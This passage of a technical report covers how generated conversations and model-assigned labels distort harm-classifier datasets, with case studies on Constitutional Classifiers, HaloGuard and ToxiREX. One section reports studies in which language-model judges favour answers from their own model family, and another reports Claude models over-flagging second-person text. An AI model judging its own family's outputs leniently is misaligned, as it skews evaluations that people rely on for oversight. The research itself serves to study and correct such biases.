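When the training and test hypotheses came from the same writer, the classifiers scored 86% to 96% on hypotheses written by models and 72% on those written by people. The patterns in the models' hypotheses were also cruder than those in people's. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 false hypotheses, over a fifth of all the false ones it wrote. Many of the words that gave away the label came from the prompt. Its example of a false hypothesis had pets sitting on a couch, and "sitting" and "couch" became signs of a false hypothesis in Mistral's data.

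A generated context resembles these hypotheses because the generator writes it to order, with the label in the prompt. Newer models may write differently, but using one instruction for harmful contexts and another for benign ones can still lead them to produce two recognisable kinds of text.

### Harmful and harmless texts from different sources

A dataset builder with plenty of harmless conversations from a platform may generate only the harmful ones. Every generated conversation is then harmful, so a classifier can get the labels right by detecting machine writing.

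Machine writing can be very easy to detect. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, examined a dataset used to train detectors of generated text. An older Claude model had begun 94.7% of its texts with "Here is" or a similar phrase, while ChatGPT had done so in only eight of about 14,000. In one example classified by a detector trained on the Claude texts, words from the opening phrase were among the ten features that most influenced the result. The dataset also contained refusals, including about 1,700 from Google's PaLM. In a safety dataset, refusals would mostly end up in the harmful half, so a classifier could learn to treat an apology as a sign of harm.

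*Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) reports that mixing human-written and generated texts can badly distort tests of methods for guessing whether a text was in a language model's training data. When people had written all the texts, the methods had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When generated texts replaced those from outside the training data, the scores ranged from 0.02 to almost 1. Many methods misclassified the generated texts as training data, which explains the scores far below chance.

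The same problem can arise when harmful and harmless requests come from different existing datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on data combined in this way. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same two datasets, but recognised between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, with most scores above 95%.

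Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded a subset of the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. GPT-4o had written both versions, so machine style alone doesn't explain the difference. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets.

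Researchers still combine datasets in this way. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained a probe on 300 harmful requests from one dataset and 300 harmless ones from another, and acknowledges that the probe may have picked up differences in source, topic or phrasing.

### Dialogues that do not match the request

A label taken from the prompt records what the builder requested, which may not be what the generator wrote. Suppose a builder requests 1,000 bullying dialogues and 1,000 harmless ones, and a third of the bullying dialogues contain no bullying while all the harmless ones are correct. Then 333 of the 2,000 labels, or 16.7%, are wrong. The one-third in this hypothetical example comes from Kazemi and colleagues, whose human raters found bullying in only 66.7% of the GPT-4o excerpts they read.

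All 333 errors are dialogues without bullying that are labelled "bullying", and they make up a quarter of the 1,333 dialogues without it. A classifier that judged every dialogue correctly would score 83.3% against these labels, while one that had learned to recognise the traces of each prompt could score 100%. Testing on labels from the same prompts would therefore favour the worse classifier. Generating more dialogues in the same way would not help, because errors in one direction don't cancel out.

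Real datasets, including ToxiGen, have similarly uneven errors. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 100 of Llama 2's hypotheses for each label, they agreed that 98% of the supposedly false ones were false, but that only 73% of the supposedly true ones were true.

Labels from the prompt can still be good enough for some tasks. In *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* (2023), a model wrote news stories from headlines, some of them meant to produce stories about assaults. Researchers trained one classifier on labels taken from the headlines and another on human labels for generated stories. The classifier trained on headline labels did at least as well on real news. But a story written from a headline about an assault will usually contain one, whereas models often tone down bullying or abuse, so builders of safety datasets have more reason to check their labels.

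### Testing a dataset for leakage

#### The context-only test

This test adapts the hypothesis-only experiment to conversations and needs no new data:

1. Divide the dataset into a training part and a test part, keeping all contexts for the same statement in the same part.
2. Delete the statement from every example, leaving only the context and the label.
3. Train one classifier that counts words and another based on a language model. A third that sees only the length of the context is also worth training.
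4. Compare their accuracy on the test part with the chance level, which is the share of the most common label.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, chance accuracy is 50%. In *ModelCitizens*, raters labeled 40.0% of the posts with context as toxic, so a classifier that always answered "not toxic" would be right 60.0% of the time. Scores also vary by chance when the test set is small. With 400 examples and a chance level of 50%, guessing will score between about 45% and 55% in 19 tests out of 20.

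If the word-counting classifier beats chance, the builder can list the words that predict a label. Proebsting and Poliak listed every word for which at least 80% of the hypotheses containing it shared a label. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to search for less obvious patterns. A language model reads training texts without their labels, proposes surface patterns and writes each as a true-or-false rule that a computer can apply to every text. The method then edits texts to test whether a classifier depends on these patterns.

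With human labels, the builder can also test the classifier on contexts that came from a "harmful" prompt but that people judged harmless in combination with the statement. If a classifier trained on the prompts' labels still labels nearly all of these contexts harmful, it has probably learned traces of the instruction.

#### Telling leakage from real evidence

A classifier that sees only the context can beat chance even if the generating instructions haven't leaked into the labels. In a context-sensitive dataset, the context is supposed to affect the label, as it did for many of the real Reddit comments that Yu and colleagues studied. Yue and Vance found that raters of news comments were more likely to call a reply toxic if the parent comment was toxic, so a classifier that saw only the parent comments should beat chance on that real data too.

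Running the context-only test on real conversations of the same kind gives a rough idea of what score to expect without leakage. A much higher score on the generated set suggests leakage, though it could also mean that the builder chose more context-sensitive statements.

Swapping contexts between statements separates the two more directly, because real evidence depends on the statement as well as the context. A question about "that 'hell out' movie" makes "Keep the hell out" a helpful answer, but it wouldn't excuse "You're too stupid to understand it." A leaked trace, such as a calm tone or the word "myth", suggests the same label whatever the statement is. The test has four steps:

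1. Exchange the contexts of statements about the same topic or group.
2. Have people discard combinations that make no sense and label the rest, without telling them where each context came from.
3. Have a classifier trained on the original dataset label the same combinations.
4. Look at the cases where people's label differs from the one the context had before. A classifier that uses the statement and context together should agree with people. A classifier that relies on traces will repeat the context's old label.

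Suppose people label 200 swapped examples, and their labels match the contexts' old labels in 120 cases and differ in 80. A classifier that uses only the context could score 60% overall, but it would get all 80 changed cases wrong. Three raters per example would make 600 judgements, costing about $30 at the five cents Yu and colleagues paid for each.

Swapped conversations may also be less coherent, which could confuse a classifier that has learned the right thing. To check for this, the builder can also swap contexts that had the same label. If accuracy also falls on the swapped conversations that people still label the same way, incoherence is probably part of the cause.

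#### Another generator

A builder can also train a classifier on one generator's conversations and test it on another's. A large drop in score suggests that the classifier learned patterns specific to the first generator. In the table above, the classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored 96% on GPT-4's sentences, 73% on Llama 2's and 68% on Mistral's. Some of the drop may be due to wrong labels, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with only 83.7% of Mistral's labels.

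A small drop doesn't show that the data are free of give-aways, because different generators produce similar ones. The same classifier still scored about twice the chance level on the other two models' hypotheses. The classifier trained on people's hypotheses even scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses than on people's. Give-aways can also come from the prompt, so the second generator should get a prompt with different wording and examples.

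#### Real conversations

The final test uses real conversations with human labels. Harmful and harmless examples should come from the same platform, or the classifier may again tell them apart by their source. The builder should also keep these conversations out of the prompts and examples used for generation.

A random sample will mostly contain easy cases, so it needs extra harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones, such as friends swearing at each other or people quoting an insult to object to it. A classifier that has learned to detect traces of the generating instructions instead of harm is most likely to fail on these.

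### Reducing leakage

Deleting every example that the context-only classifier gets right can create new traces and may discard useful evidence. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a builder deletes all the false hypotheses containing "no", the word will mostly appear in the other two classes and become a sign of those. They suggest balancing the traces across labels instead.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) does this with matched examples. Phrases such as "nobody is" almost always went with a false hypothesis, so a model wrote counterparts in which the hypothesis was true. In the new test set, each phrase appeared equally often with both labels. This only balances the phrases that the researchers found. It also changed the mix of labels. Hypotheses that might be true had no counterparts, so they fell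 to a sixth of the combined data. Always guessing one of the other labels would then be right 41.7% of the time, so the chance level needs recalculating.

Another approach changes the training instead of the data. The method in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only classifier. It raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points, but SNLI's test examples contain the same traces, so ignoring them does little to improve accuracy there. A test without the traces would be more informative.

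Collecting human labels after generation, as in *ModelCitizens*, corrects the label when a dialogue doesn't match what the generator was asked to write, but it doesn't remove traces of the instructions from the text. If a thread is hostile and raters call the statement harmful, the label may be right and still be easy to guess from the thread's tone.

Dataset builders can reduce the traces that instructions leave by changing the prompts. The harmful and benign versions should use the same generator, length limits, filters and examples, and differ only in what they specify about the speaker's meaning. Both versions should also include contexts whose tone doesn't match the label. For example, the benign version could include hostile threads where the statement objects to an insult, and the harmful version could include polite threads where the statement is the insult.

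If each statement appears in both a harmful and a benign context, the statement alone doesn't reveal the label, but any remaining difference between the contexts still can. Matched pairs therefore help most when their contexts are also similar.

#### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used generated data to train classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous weapons information. The researchers start with a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids content about obtaining restricted chemicals. A model that was trained to be helpful but never trained to refuse then writes requests covering the list, followed by harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model filters out accidental refusals.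 The researchers translate and rephrase the texts for variety, and add a pool of harmless texts from other sources.

Because one model writes both kinds of answer to the same request, neither the topic nor the generator should reveal the label. Sharma and colleagues also tested classifiers without the generated harmless texts, keeping only the pool from other sources. Including the generated texts improved the classifiers' ability to block harmful requests by more than 40%. The researchers think these texts helped the classifiers learn the boundary between harmless and harmful content. Without them, the classifiers may also have learned to associate the generator's style with harm.

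In a second experiment, which supports their explanation, the researchers removed one of three kinds of generated harmless text at a time: harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, which these classifiers were supposed to ignore. Each removal hurt performance, which style alone would not explain, because plenty of generated harmless text remained. But neither experiment measured leakage directly, so both explanations may be partly right.

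Harmless examples close to the boundary can also have the wrong label. Sharma and colleagues left out one batch of supposedly benign examples because the examples were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier.

Tests of the classifiers on real conversations show why a random sample isn't enough. On 5,000 random conversations with Claude, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. On 1,000 real chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% that the chatbot had not refused.

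#### HaloGuard 1.0

*HaloGuard 1.0*, released by Astroware AI in July 2026, applies this approach to a wider range of harms. It classifies users' requests before they reach a chatbot. Its developers pair each harmful subcategory with a benign counterpart on the same topic. For instance, a request for help with arson and a question about fire investigation may both mention accelerants, so the classifier can't label them by that word alone.

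The developers also use *style anchoring*, in which the generator imitates the length, tone and vocabulary of a request retrieved from a collection of real and benchmark prompts. The generator writes each harmful request together with its benign counterpart, so both should have the same style. Generated texts tended to be longer than requested, so the developers adjusted the target lengths. They also keep each pair and all its translations in the same data split, so that a classifier isn't trained on one half of a pair and tested on the other.

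The wording of the benign counterparts could still reveal their label. Each uses one of nine legitimate purposes, such as law, history or journalism, so a model could learn to treat a scholarly tone as a sign of harmlessness. The developers try to prevent this by adding the same framings, including educational ones, to harmful and benign requests.

In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful requests, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless requests too, but this only partly solved the problem. The smaller of the two released models still wrongly flags 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with about 22% in English.

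The technical report attributes these errors partly to a shortage of harmful examples in those languages, but its figures don't fit that explanation well. Harmful requests make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. The share is lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), yet the model wrongly flags only 22.5% of harmless requests in those languages.

The smaller model's F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, averages 90.9 across seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open model. These results don't prove that style anchoring works. The developers also changed many other things, including the pairs, the languages and the underlying model, and they report no *ablation* of style anchoring, meaning a comparison with and without it.

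The benchmarks also favour the technique, because some of the style anchors came from the training portions of four of the seven. The model's two largest leads over the best competitor are on two of these four, ToxicChat (7.9 points) and WildGuardTest (7.0). It may have done well partly because it had seen their style. A fair ablation would train the same model on the same pairs with and without anchors, then test both versions on real requests from a source that supplied no anchors.

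## What happens when a language model also assigns the labels

The last section described false patterns that entered the data when a model wrote the text. The *labeller*, the person or model that decides whether a statement is harmful, can also introduce false patterns, even if people wrote every message. A *silver label* is a label assigned by a model instead of a human rater.

Researchers have used software to assign labels for years. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Researchers used its scores to label text, filter language models' training data and evaluate the finished models. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, will keep it running until December 31, 2026, and won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.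 Language models are the obvious replacement. They can process a whole conversation, while Perspective scored each text without its context, but they also make errors.

### Random and systematic errors

A labeller's errors are random if every message with the same true label has the same chance of being mislabelled. Suppose a labeller randomly mislabels 10% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. If a share *p* of some kind of message is harmful, the labeller will label 0.1 + 0.8*p* of them harmful. That is 10% for a kind that is never harmful, 50% for one that is harmful half the time, and 90% for one that is always harmful. Kinds that are harmful more often are still labelled harmful more often, and each kind stays on the same side of 50%, so a classifier with enough examples can still learn the right rule.

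Labelling errors are systematic if they depend on a feature of the message other than its harmfulness, such as its length or a particular word. A classifier trained on those labels can learn to treat that feature as a sign of harm, and more examples will only reinforce the mistake. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split a classifier's expected error into the distance between the true labels and the labeller's, and the classifier's error in imitating the labeller, which is the only part that more training data reduces.

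### A labeller that mistakes "you" for toxicity

Yue and Vance compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. For each comment, the models answered the same question as the raters. A comment counted as non-toxic if fewer than half of its raters had called it toxic. The table shows how often each labeller flagged non-toxic comments as toxic, grouped by how many second-person words (such as "you", "your" and "yourself") the comments contained.

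| Labeller | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater, judged against the others | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify, an older toxicity classifier | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

This matters for conversations because replies address people more often than opening comments do. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. The share of comments labelled toxic falls by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply in the raters' labels but rises by 0.93 points per level in Haiku's. Haiku's increase comes to 4.7 points over five levels, in a collection where raters labelled only 7.6% of comments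 toxic.

When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the difference between the two trends disappeared. When they replaced "you" with third-person words throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments and had Haiku relabel them, the difference shrank by two thirds.

The models may detect some hostility that the raters missed, but this is unlikely to explain most of the pattern. Some of the raters' judgements look generous, since none of them called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic. But raters who saw the parent comment found no rise in toxicity with depth either. In another test, changing "they" to "you" in clearly harmless replies that contained no "you" raised the share Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%. Nobody rated the edited comments, and the change may have made a few of them ruder.

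The raters had judged each comment alone. Showing Haiku the parent comment as well widened the gap between its trend and the raters' from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, counting replies only, even though the parent might have helped it recognise "you" as an ordinary part of a reply. Rewriting "you" in both comments removed only 25% of this larger gap, measured among replies where at least one of the two comments addressed someone, so the word is only part of the cause when Haiku sees the parent.

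Seeing the parent also strengthened the link between toxic parents and toxic replies in the raters' labels but weakened it in Haiku's. When Haiku labeled replies without seeing the parent, it was 1.46 times as likely to flag a reply if it had also flagged the parent. When it saw the parent, the ratio fell to 1.24. A model given the context therefore doesn't necessarily use it as people do, which is a serious problem for a dataset about context.

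Revised prompts did not fix the trend. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic widened the gap by 0.26 points per level, and letting it reason at length widened it by 0.83. Adding eight labelled examples slightly improved its agreement with the raters but widened the gap by 0.29.

The bias extends beyond Haiku and news sites. Yue and Vance tested seven language models and had each flag about as many comments as the raters did. All seven flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. The effect on the depth trend varied by model and was indistinguishable from zero for Google's Gemma 3. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, Haiku wrongly flagged comments with "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than those without, compared with 16.9 points on the news sites.

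In dialogues between crowd workers and chatbots, whether a turn contained a second-person word made no difference (−0.2 points), though Haiku flagged turns with three or more such words more often than turns with none. Most harmless turns in those dialogues address the other party, so "you" may stand out less. All the collections are in English, and the only commercial language models in the study are Anthropic's.

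### How a labeller's errors distort a trend

At reply depth *d*, the share of comments that a labeller flags is

q(d) = h(d) · p(d) + f(d) · (1 − p(d)),

where p(d) is the share that is really toxic, h(d) is the share of toxic comments that the labeller catches, and f(d) is the share of non-toxic comments that it wrongly flags. If h and f are the same at every depth, the labeller reports the true trend multiplied by h − f. Such errors flatten a trend but can't create one, and they can't reverse it as long as h is larger than f. If f rises with depth, the labeller reports a rise even where p is constant.

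Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, and the labeller catches 80% of the toxic ones. It also wrongly flags 5% of non-toxic comments at depth 0, rising by one percentage point per level to 11% at depth 6. As a result, the share of all comments it flags starts at 12.5% and grows by 0.9 points per level, although the share that is toxic stays the same. This labeller agrees with the human labels on about 91% of comments and has a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.58.

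A second labeller that wrongly flags 8% of non-toxic comments at every depth would make as many errors of each type as the first. Its kappa would therefore also be 0.58, but its labels would show no trend. Even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many news comments as the raters did could produce any trend between −1.30 and +1.65 points per level, depending on the depths at which its errors occurred.

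Agreement is still informative, because on six of the seven collections in the study, labellers with a higher kappa tended to distort the depth trend less. On the news comments, every language model also had a lower kappa (0.10 to 0.33) than a single human rater (0.43), so a routine agreement check would have raised doubts about all of them. But the check would not have identified the best model for measuring the trend, because when all seven models flagged as many comments as the raters did, the two Claude models agreed with the raters most and also distorted the trend most.

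A common correction is to measure h and f once for the whole collection and divide the reported trend by h − f. This assumes that the error rates don't change with depth. Haiku caught about 65% of toxic comments (h) and wrongly flagged about 19% of the others (f), so the correction increases its false rise from 0.93 to 2.02.

### Statements that become replies

Yue and Vance did not study generated datasets, so applying their results to such datasets is an inference. A builder who turns single statements into replies may reword some of them to address someone. If changing "they" to "you" has the same effect as in the experiment with harmless replies, a model like Haiku would wrongly flag about 48 more of every 1,000 harmless statements. These errors would all be false positives involving the same words, so a classifier trained on the labels could learn to treat addressing someone as a sign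 of harm and flag ordinary advice and disagreement on a real forum.

If the labeling model over-flags text with second-person words, pairing each statement with a harmful and a benign context wouldn't solve the problem. Both versions contain the same number of those words, so the model would label both harmful, and the benign version's label would be wrong. A builder who discards pairs with identical labels would then lose many of the statements that address someone, including much of the friendly swearing and banter that context is supposed to clarify. More careful generation prompts can reduce label leakage, but they wouldn't prevent this error, because it occurs during labeling, after the text is written.

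### Classifiers trained on model labels

Lu and Smith measured how silver labels affect a classifier trained on them. They used four datasets with human labels: film reviews sorted as positive or negative, product descriptions sorted by category, political manifestos sorted by stance, and tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language. Two small Qwen2.5 models labelled the training texts after seeing three examples. Lu and Smith then trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on each set of labels. They repeated every training run five times, and the table shows the average accuracy in percent.

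| Training labels | Reviews | Products | Manifestos | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.8 | 96.3 | 83.6 | 91.1 |
| Smaller Qwen model | 93.3 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 86.9 |
| Larger Qwen model | 93.0 | 92.7 | 71.5 | 83.9 |
| Larger model, uncertain labels replaced | 93.3 | 91.8 | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| Larger model, inconsistent labels replaced | 93.5 | 95.1 | 81.6 | 89.2 |

Training classifiers on model labels did little harm on film reviews and much more on manifestos and tweets. Accuracy understates the harm on tweets because most of them belong to one class. A score that counts every class equally fell from 75.2 with human labels to 56.5 with the larger model's labels. Classifiers trained on the larger model's labels also agreed with each other less often. On manifestos, all five gave the same answer for 30% of texts, compared with 82% for the five trained on human labels.

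The last two rows of the table show two attempts to correct the model's labels. *Entropy filtering* replaced the labels the model was least certain about with human ones. The *consistency ensemble* had the model label each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and replaced the labels that changed. Lu and Smith report that these methods recovered 60% to 75% of the gap to human labels. Their accuracy figures support this only for the ensemble, which recovered between 57% and 84% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Filtering lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, though the drop on tweets was smaller than the variation between training runs and could be chance. The ensemble's gain depended on the human labels, not on better labelling by the model.

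Neither method seems well suited to errors like Haiku's. Both target labels that the model is uncertain or inconsistent about, but a labeller can make the same mistake every time. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label a sample again, only 2.4% of its flags changed.

The Qwen models in this experiment are small and old, and stronger ones should come closer to human labels on many tasks.

### Text from the labeller's own family

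A model may be too lenient when it labels conversations written by itself or by another model from the same company. Most research on this is about judging which of two answers is better, so it applies only indirectly to labelling harm.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare answers written by those families. No model judged its own answers. Because a family's answers can win on quality alone, the researchers compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Every family received more support from the judge in its own family than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiar wording may explain much of this. Judges assigned each word about twice the probability when the answer came from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

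Other results are mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Beyond this shared preference, the models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company with a commercial interest in the question.

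A preference for machine-written text that models share could matter more to a dataset builder than a model's preference for text from its own family. These experiments did not test whether models also judge harm more leniently in machine-written text. If they do, similar content in a mixed dataset would get different labels depending on whether the conversation was real or generated, and switching to another company's model would not remove the difference.

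In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a GPT model and a Gemini model judged whether replies by simulated counsellors were harmful. They agreed on 60.3% of the replies that GPT-3.5 wrote and 61.9% of those that Gemini 2.5 wrote. The paper treats the similar rates as evidence against self-preference, but they can't rule it out, because agreement would fall on both sets if each judge excused replies from its own model family. The low agreement is also a problem in itself, since switching judges would change about four labels in ten. Models aren't always lenient towards their own text, either. GPT-3.5 labelled most of the harmless contexts it had written for *COBRA Frames* as offensive.

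### Reasons to use model labels anyway

Human labels are expensive. Three ratings for each of the 1.25 million news comments would cost about $188,000 at the five cents per judgement that Yu and colleagues paid. A model can also relabel a dataset whenever the definition of harm changes, and using one spares people from reading large amounts of abuse.

Model labels can also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used three models to judge how chatbots respond to risks to children. It gave the judges similar examples with human labels and weighted the judges' scores to match human judgements. The panel's kappa with parents was 0.55, compared with 0.52 between parents, though the second figure comes from only 30 prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 carried 70% of the weight, and the two Claude models in the test had the lowest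 failure rates (2.3% and 7.0%). Claude Opus 4.6 scoring its own model family too generously could have contributed to those low rates, but so could better responses from the Claude models.

Some disagreement between models and people occurs because the text is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models agreed with a human labeller about 89% of the time on texts where two other people had agreed, and 66% where those two had disagreed. A model with high average agreement on clear texts can still make systematic errors on some of them. Haiku flagged 43% of the news comments that had four or more second-person words and that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or anything similar.

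### Checking and correcting the labels

A builder can use a model for most of the labels and human raters to find and correct its errors:

1. Draw a random sample from the dataset and have at least three people label each statement, with the same context that the classifier will receive. A random sample of 2,000 news comments would include about 110 non-toxic ones with four or more second-person words. That is enough to measure an error rate of 51% to within about nine percentage points.
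2. Calculate how often the model misses harm and how often it wrongly flags harmless statements, separately for each conversational feature. Useful features include second-person words, reply depth, length, the parent's tone, and whether a person or a model wrote the text. Do the same for one human rater against the others, because people's errors can also depend on these features.
3. If the error rate changes with a feature, edit that feature in a few hundred statements and have the model label both versions. This tests whether the feature causes the errors.
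4. Correct the results with the human labels.

Correcting a simple total only requires subtraction. If a model labels 22% of the sample toxic and people label 8% toxic, the model's figure for the whole dataset is probably about 14 percentage points too high.

Threadsafe, Yue and Vance's method, extends this idea to trends and chooses the sample more efficiently. It first trains a program on a small batch of human labels to predict the human label from the language model's answer, the scores of other classifiers and the comment's place in the conversation. In four further rounds, it selects more comments for people to label, favouring those that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict. It then corrects the predictions with the human labels, giving more weight to comments that were less likely to be selected. Because the selection probabilities are known, the estimated trend is right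 on average however poor the language model's labels are.

In simulations, 1,000 human labels were typically enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but 8,000 were too few to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no trend. With three ratings per comment at five cents per rating, 1,000 labels would cost $150 and 8,000 would cost $1,200.

Threadsafe corrects a statistic about a dataset but not the individual training labels. To improve the labels, a builder can use the error rates from the second step to decide which ones people should replace. For example, people could recheck every news comment that Haiku flagged and that contains several second-person words.

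Human annotators should label the whole test set. If the same model labels the training and test data, a classifier that copies that model's errors will score higher than one that avoids them. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity in research that uses Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. They also show why builders should save the labels and record the exact version of the model. After Jigsaw retrained Perspective without a clear record of the change, the new version labelled 49% fewer prompts in a standard set as toxic.

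Model labels spare people from reading abusive messages, but human checks reduce that benefit. Yue and Vance warn that when sampling favours comments likely to be toxic, raters see a higher concentration of them. Each rater may read fewer messages but a higher proportion of abusive ones, so builders should limit how many each person labels and let raters stop at any time.

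## Taking context from real platforms

Conversations taken from a forum or a chatbot service provide context that people really wrote, and no generating prompt can leak into the labels. Dataset builders still have to decide which conversations to keep, and a poor choice can distort a dataset as badly as a poor prompt. Platform rules and privacy law also limit what builders can collect and release.

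### Cutting a comment tree into conversations

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) turns Reddit discussions in English, Spanish, German, Turkish, Dutch and Arabic into a dataset of toxic comments in context. It starts from an existing collection of just under 4.5 million comments under 31,000 posts about 15 major events between 2020 and 2023, such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey.

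Reddit comments form a tree, because several people can reply to the same comment. Raters can't read dozens of comments for every label, so the researchers cut each tree into *sub-threads*, chains in which every comment replies to the one before. They started from each comment that had no replies and traced its chain back to the top. They dropped chains shorter than three comments and scored the rest:

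score = |L − 5| + R,

where L is the number of comments in the chain and R is the number of those comments with more than one reply. The first term favours chains of about five comments, and the second favours chains that leave the rest of the tree intact. The researchers kept the chain with the lowest score, removed its comments from the tree and repeated the process until no chain was left.

Here is an invented tree of nine comments:

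- A
  - B (replies to A)
    - C (replies to B)
      - D (replies to C)
        - E (replies to D)
          - F (replies to E)
      - G (replies to C)
    - H (replies to B)
      - I (replies to H)

It contains three chains:

| Chain | L | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–D–E–F | 6 | 2 (B and C) | 3 |
| A–B–C–G | 4 | 2 (B and C) | 3 |
| A–B–H–I | 4 | 1 (B) | 2 |

A–B–H–I has the lowest score, so it becomes the first sub-thread. C–D–E–F and C–G remain. C–G is too short, so C–D–E–F becomes the second sub-thread and only G is left unused. Taking the longest chain first would have left three comments unused, because G and H–I would both have been too short.

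The rule has a serious drawback for a dataset about context. C replies to B, but the rule puts B in the other sub-thread, so raters who judge C see the post and the comments after C, but not B. If B asked for the title of the "hell out" movie and C was "Keep the hell out", the raters would make the mistake that context should prevent. A builder who uses the rule can avoid this by showing B above C without asking for a label on B, though the raters would then have one more comment to read.

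The shortest sub-thread in the published data has four comments rather than the stated minimum of three, perhaps because that minimum excludes the last comment. The longest has ten in nearly every language, which suggests an upper limit that isn't mentioned in the description of the rule.

### What a model filter may remove

Schouten and colleagues suspected that few of the sub-threads contained anything toxic, so they had GPT-4o judge the comments in context. It found toxicity in about 10% of the sub-threads, and they kept only those 24,989. This implies that there were roughly 250,000 sub-threads before the filter, or 1.3 million comments at about five per sub-thread. More than two thirds of the original comments had therefore already dropped out by then, presumably because most of them belonged to short exchanges.

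The filter may well have removed some threads in which the toxicity was only implied. The researchers argue that it should keep most toxic threads, including these, because language models tend to call too much text toxic. But the prompt they printed asks whether a comment is hate speech, and a sneer at another user can be toxic without being hate speech. GPT-4o also missed implied toxicity in the threads that did pass. In a close analysis that used a different prompt, it found no toxic implication in 14 of 47 English comments in which all the raters had found one.

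Even a low rate of misses would matter, because the filter rejected about nine sub-threads for each one it kept. If 2% of the rejected sub-threads were toxic, the dataset would be missing about 4,500 toxic sub-threads, mostly the subtle cases that a dataset about context needs. A builder can estimate the loss by having people read a random sample of rejected sub-threads. If they find nothing toxic in 300, the true rate is probably below 1%, but up to about 2,250 toxic sub-threads could still be missing.

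The filter also affects the harmless examples, which all come from threads in which GPT-4o found something toxic. They are good training data for a classifier because they share topics, and often speakers, with the harmful comments. But testing on them can't show how often the classifier would raise false alarms in ordinary, calm discussions.

GPT-4o then labelled about 125,000 comments for training, and people labelled the 2,918 test comments. Three native or fluent speakers judged each test comment, with experts for English and Dutch and students for the other languages. They first decided whether the comment might come across as toxic, polarising or negative towards anyone. If so, they wrote down what it implied and answered further questions about it. In one thread, a user asks why Ukrainian refugees think it is acceptable to join a Pride parade in Poland, and another replies, "Maybe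 they think human rights are for all humans". The raters marked the reply as counter speech, which they could not have recognised without seeing the question.

Raters agreed moderately on whether a comment was toxic, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, ranging from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish. By majority vote, they judged 45% of the test comments possibly toxic, while GPT-4o labeled about a third of the training comments toxic. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers balanced the test set across several kinds of toxicity.

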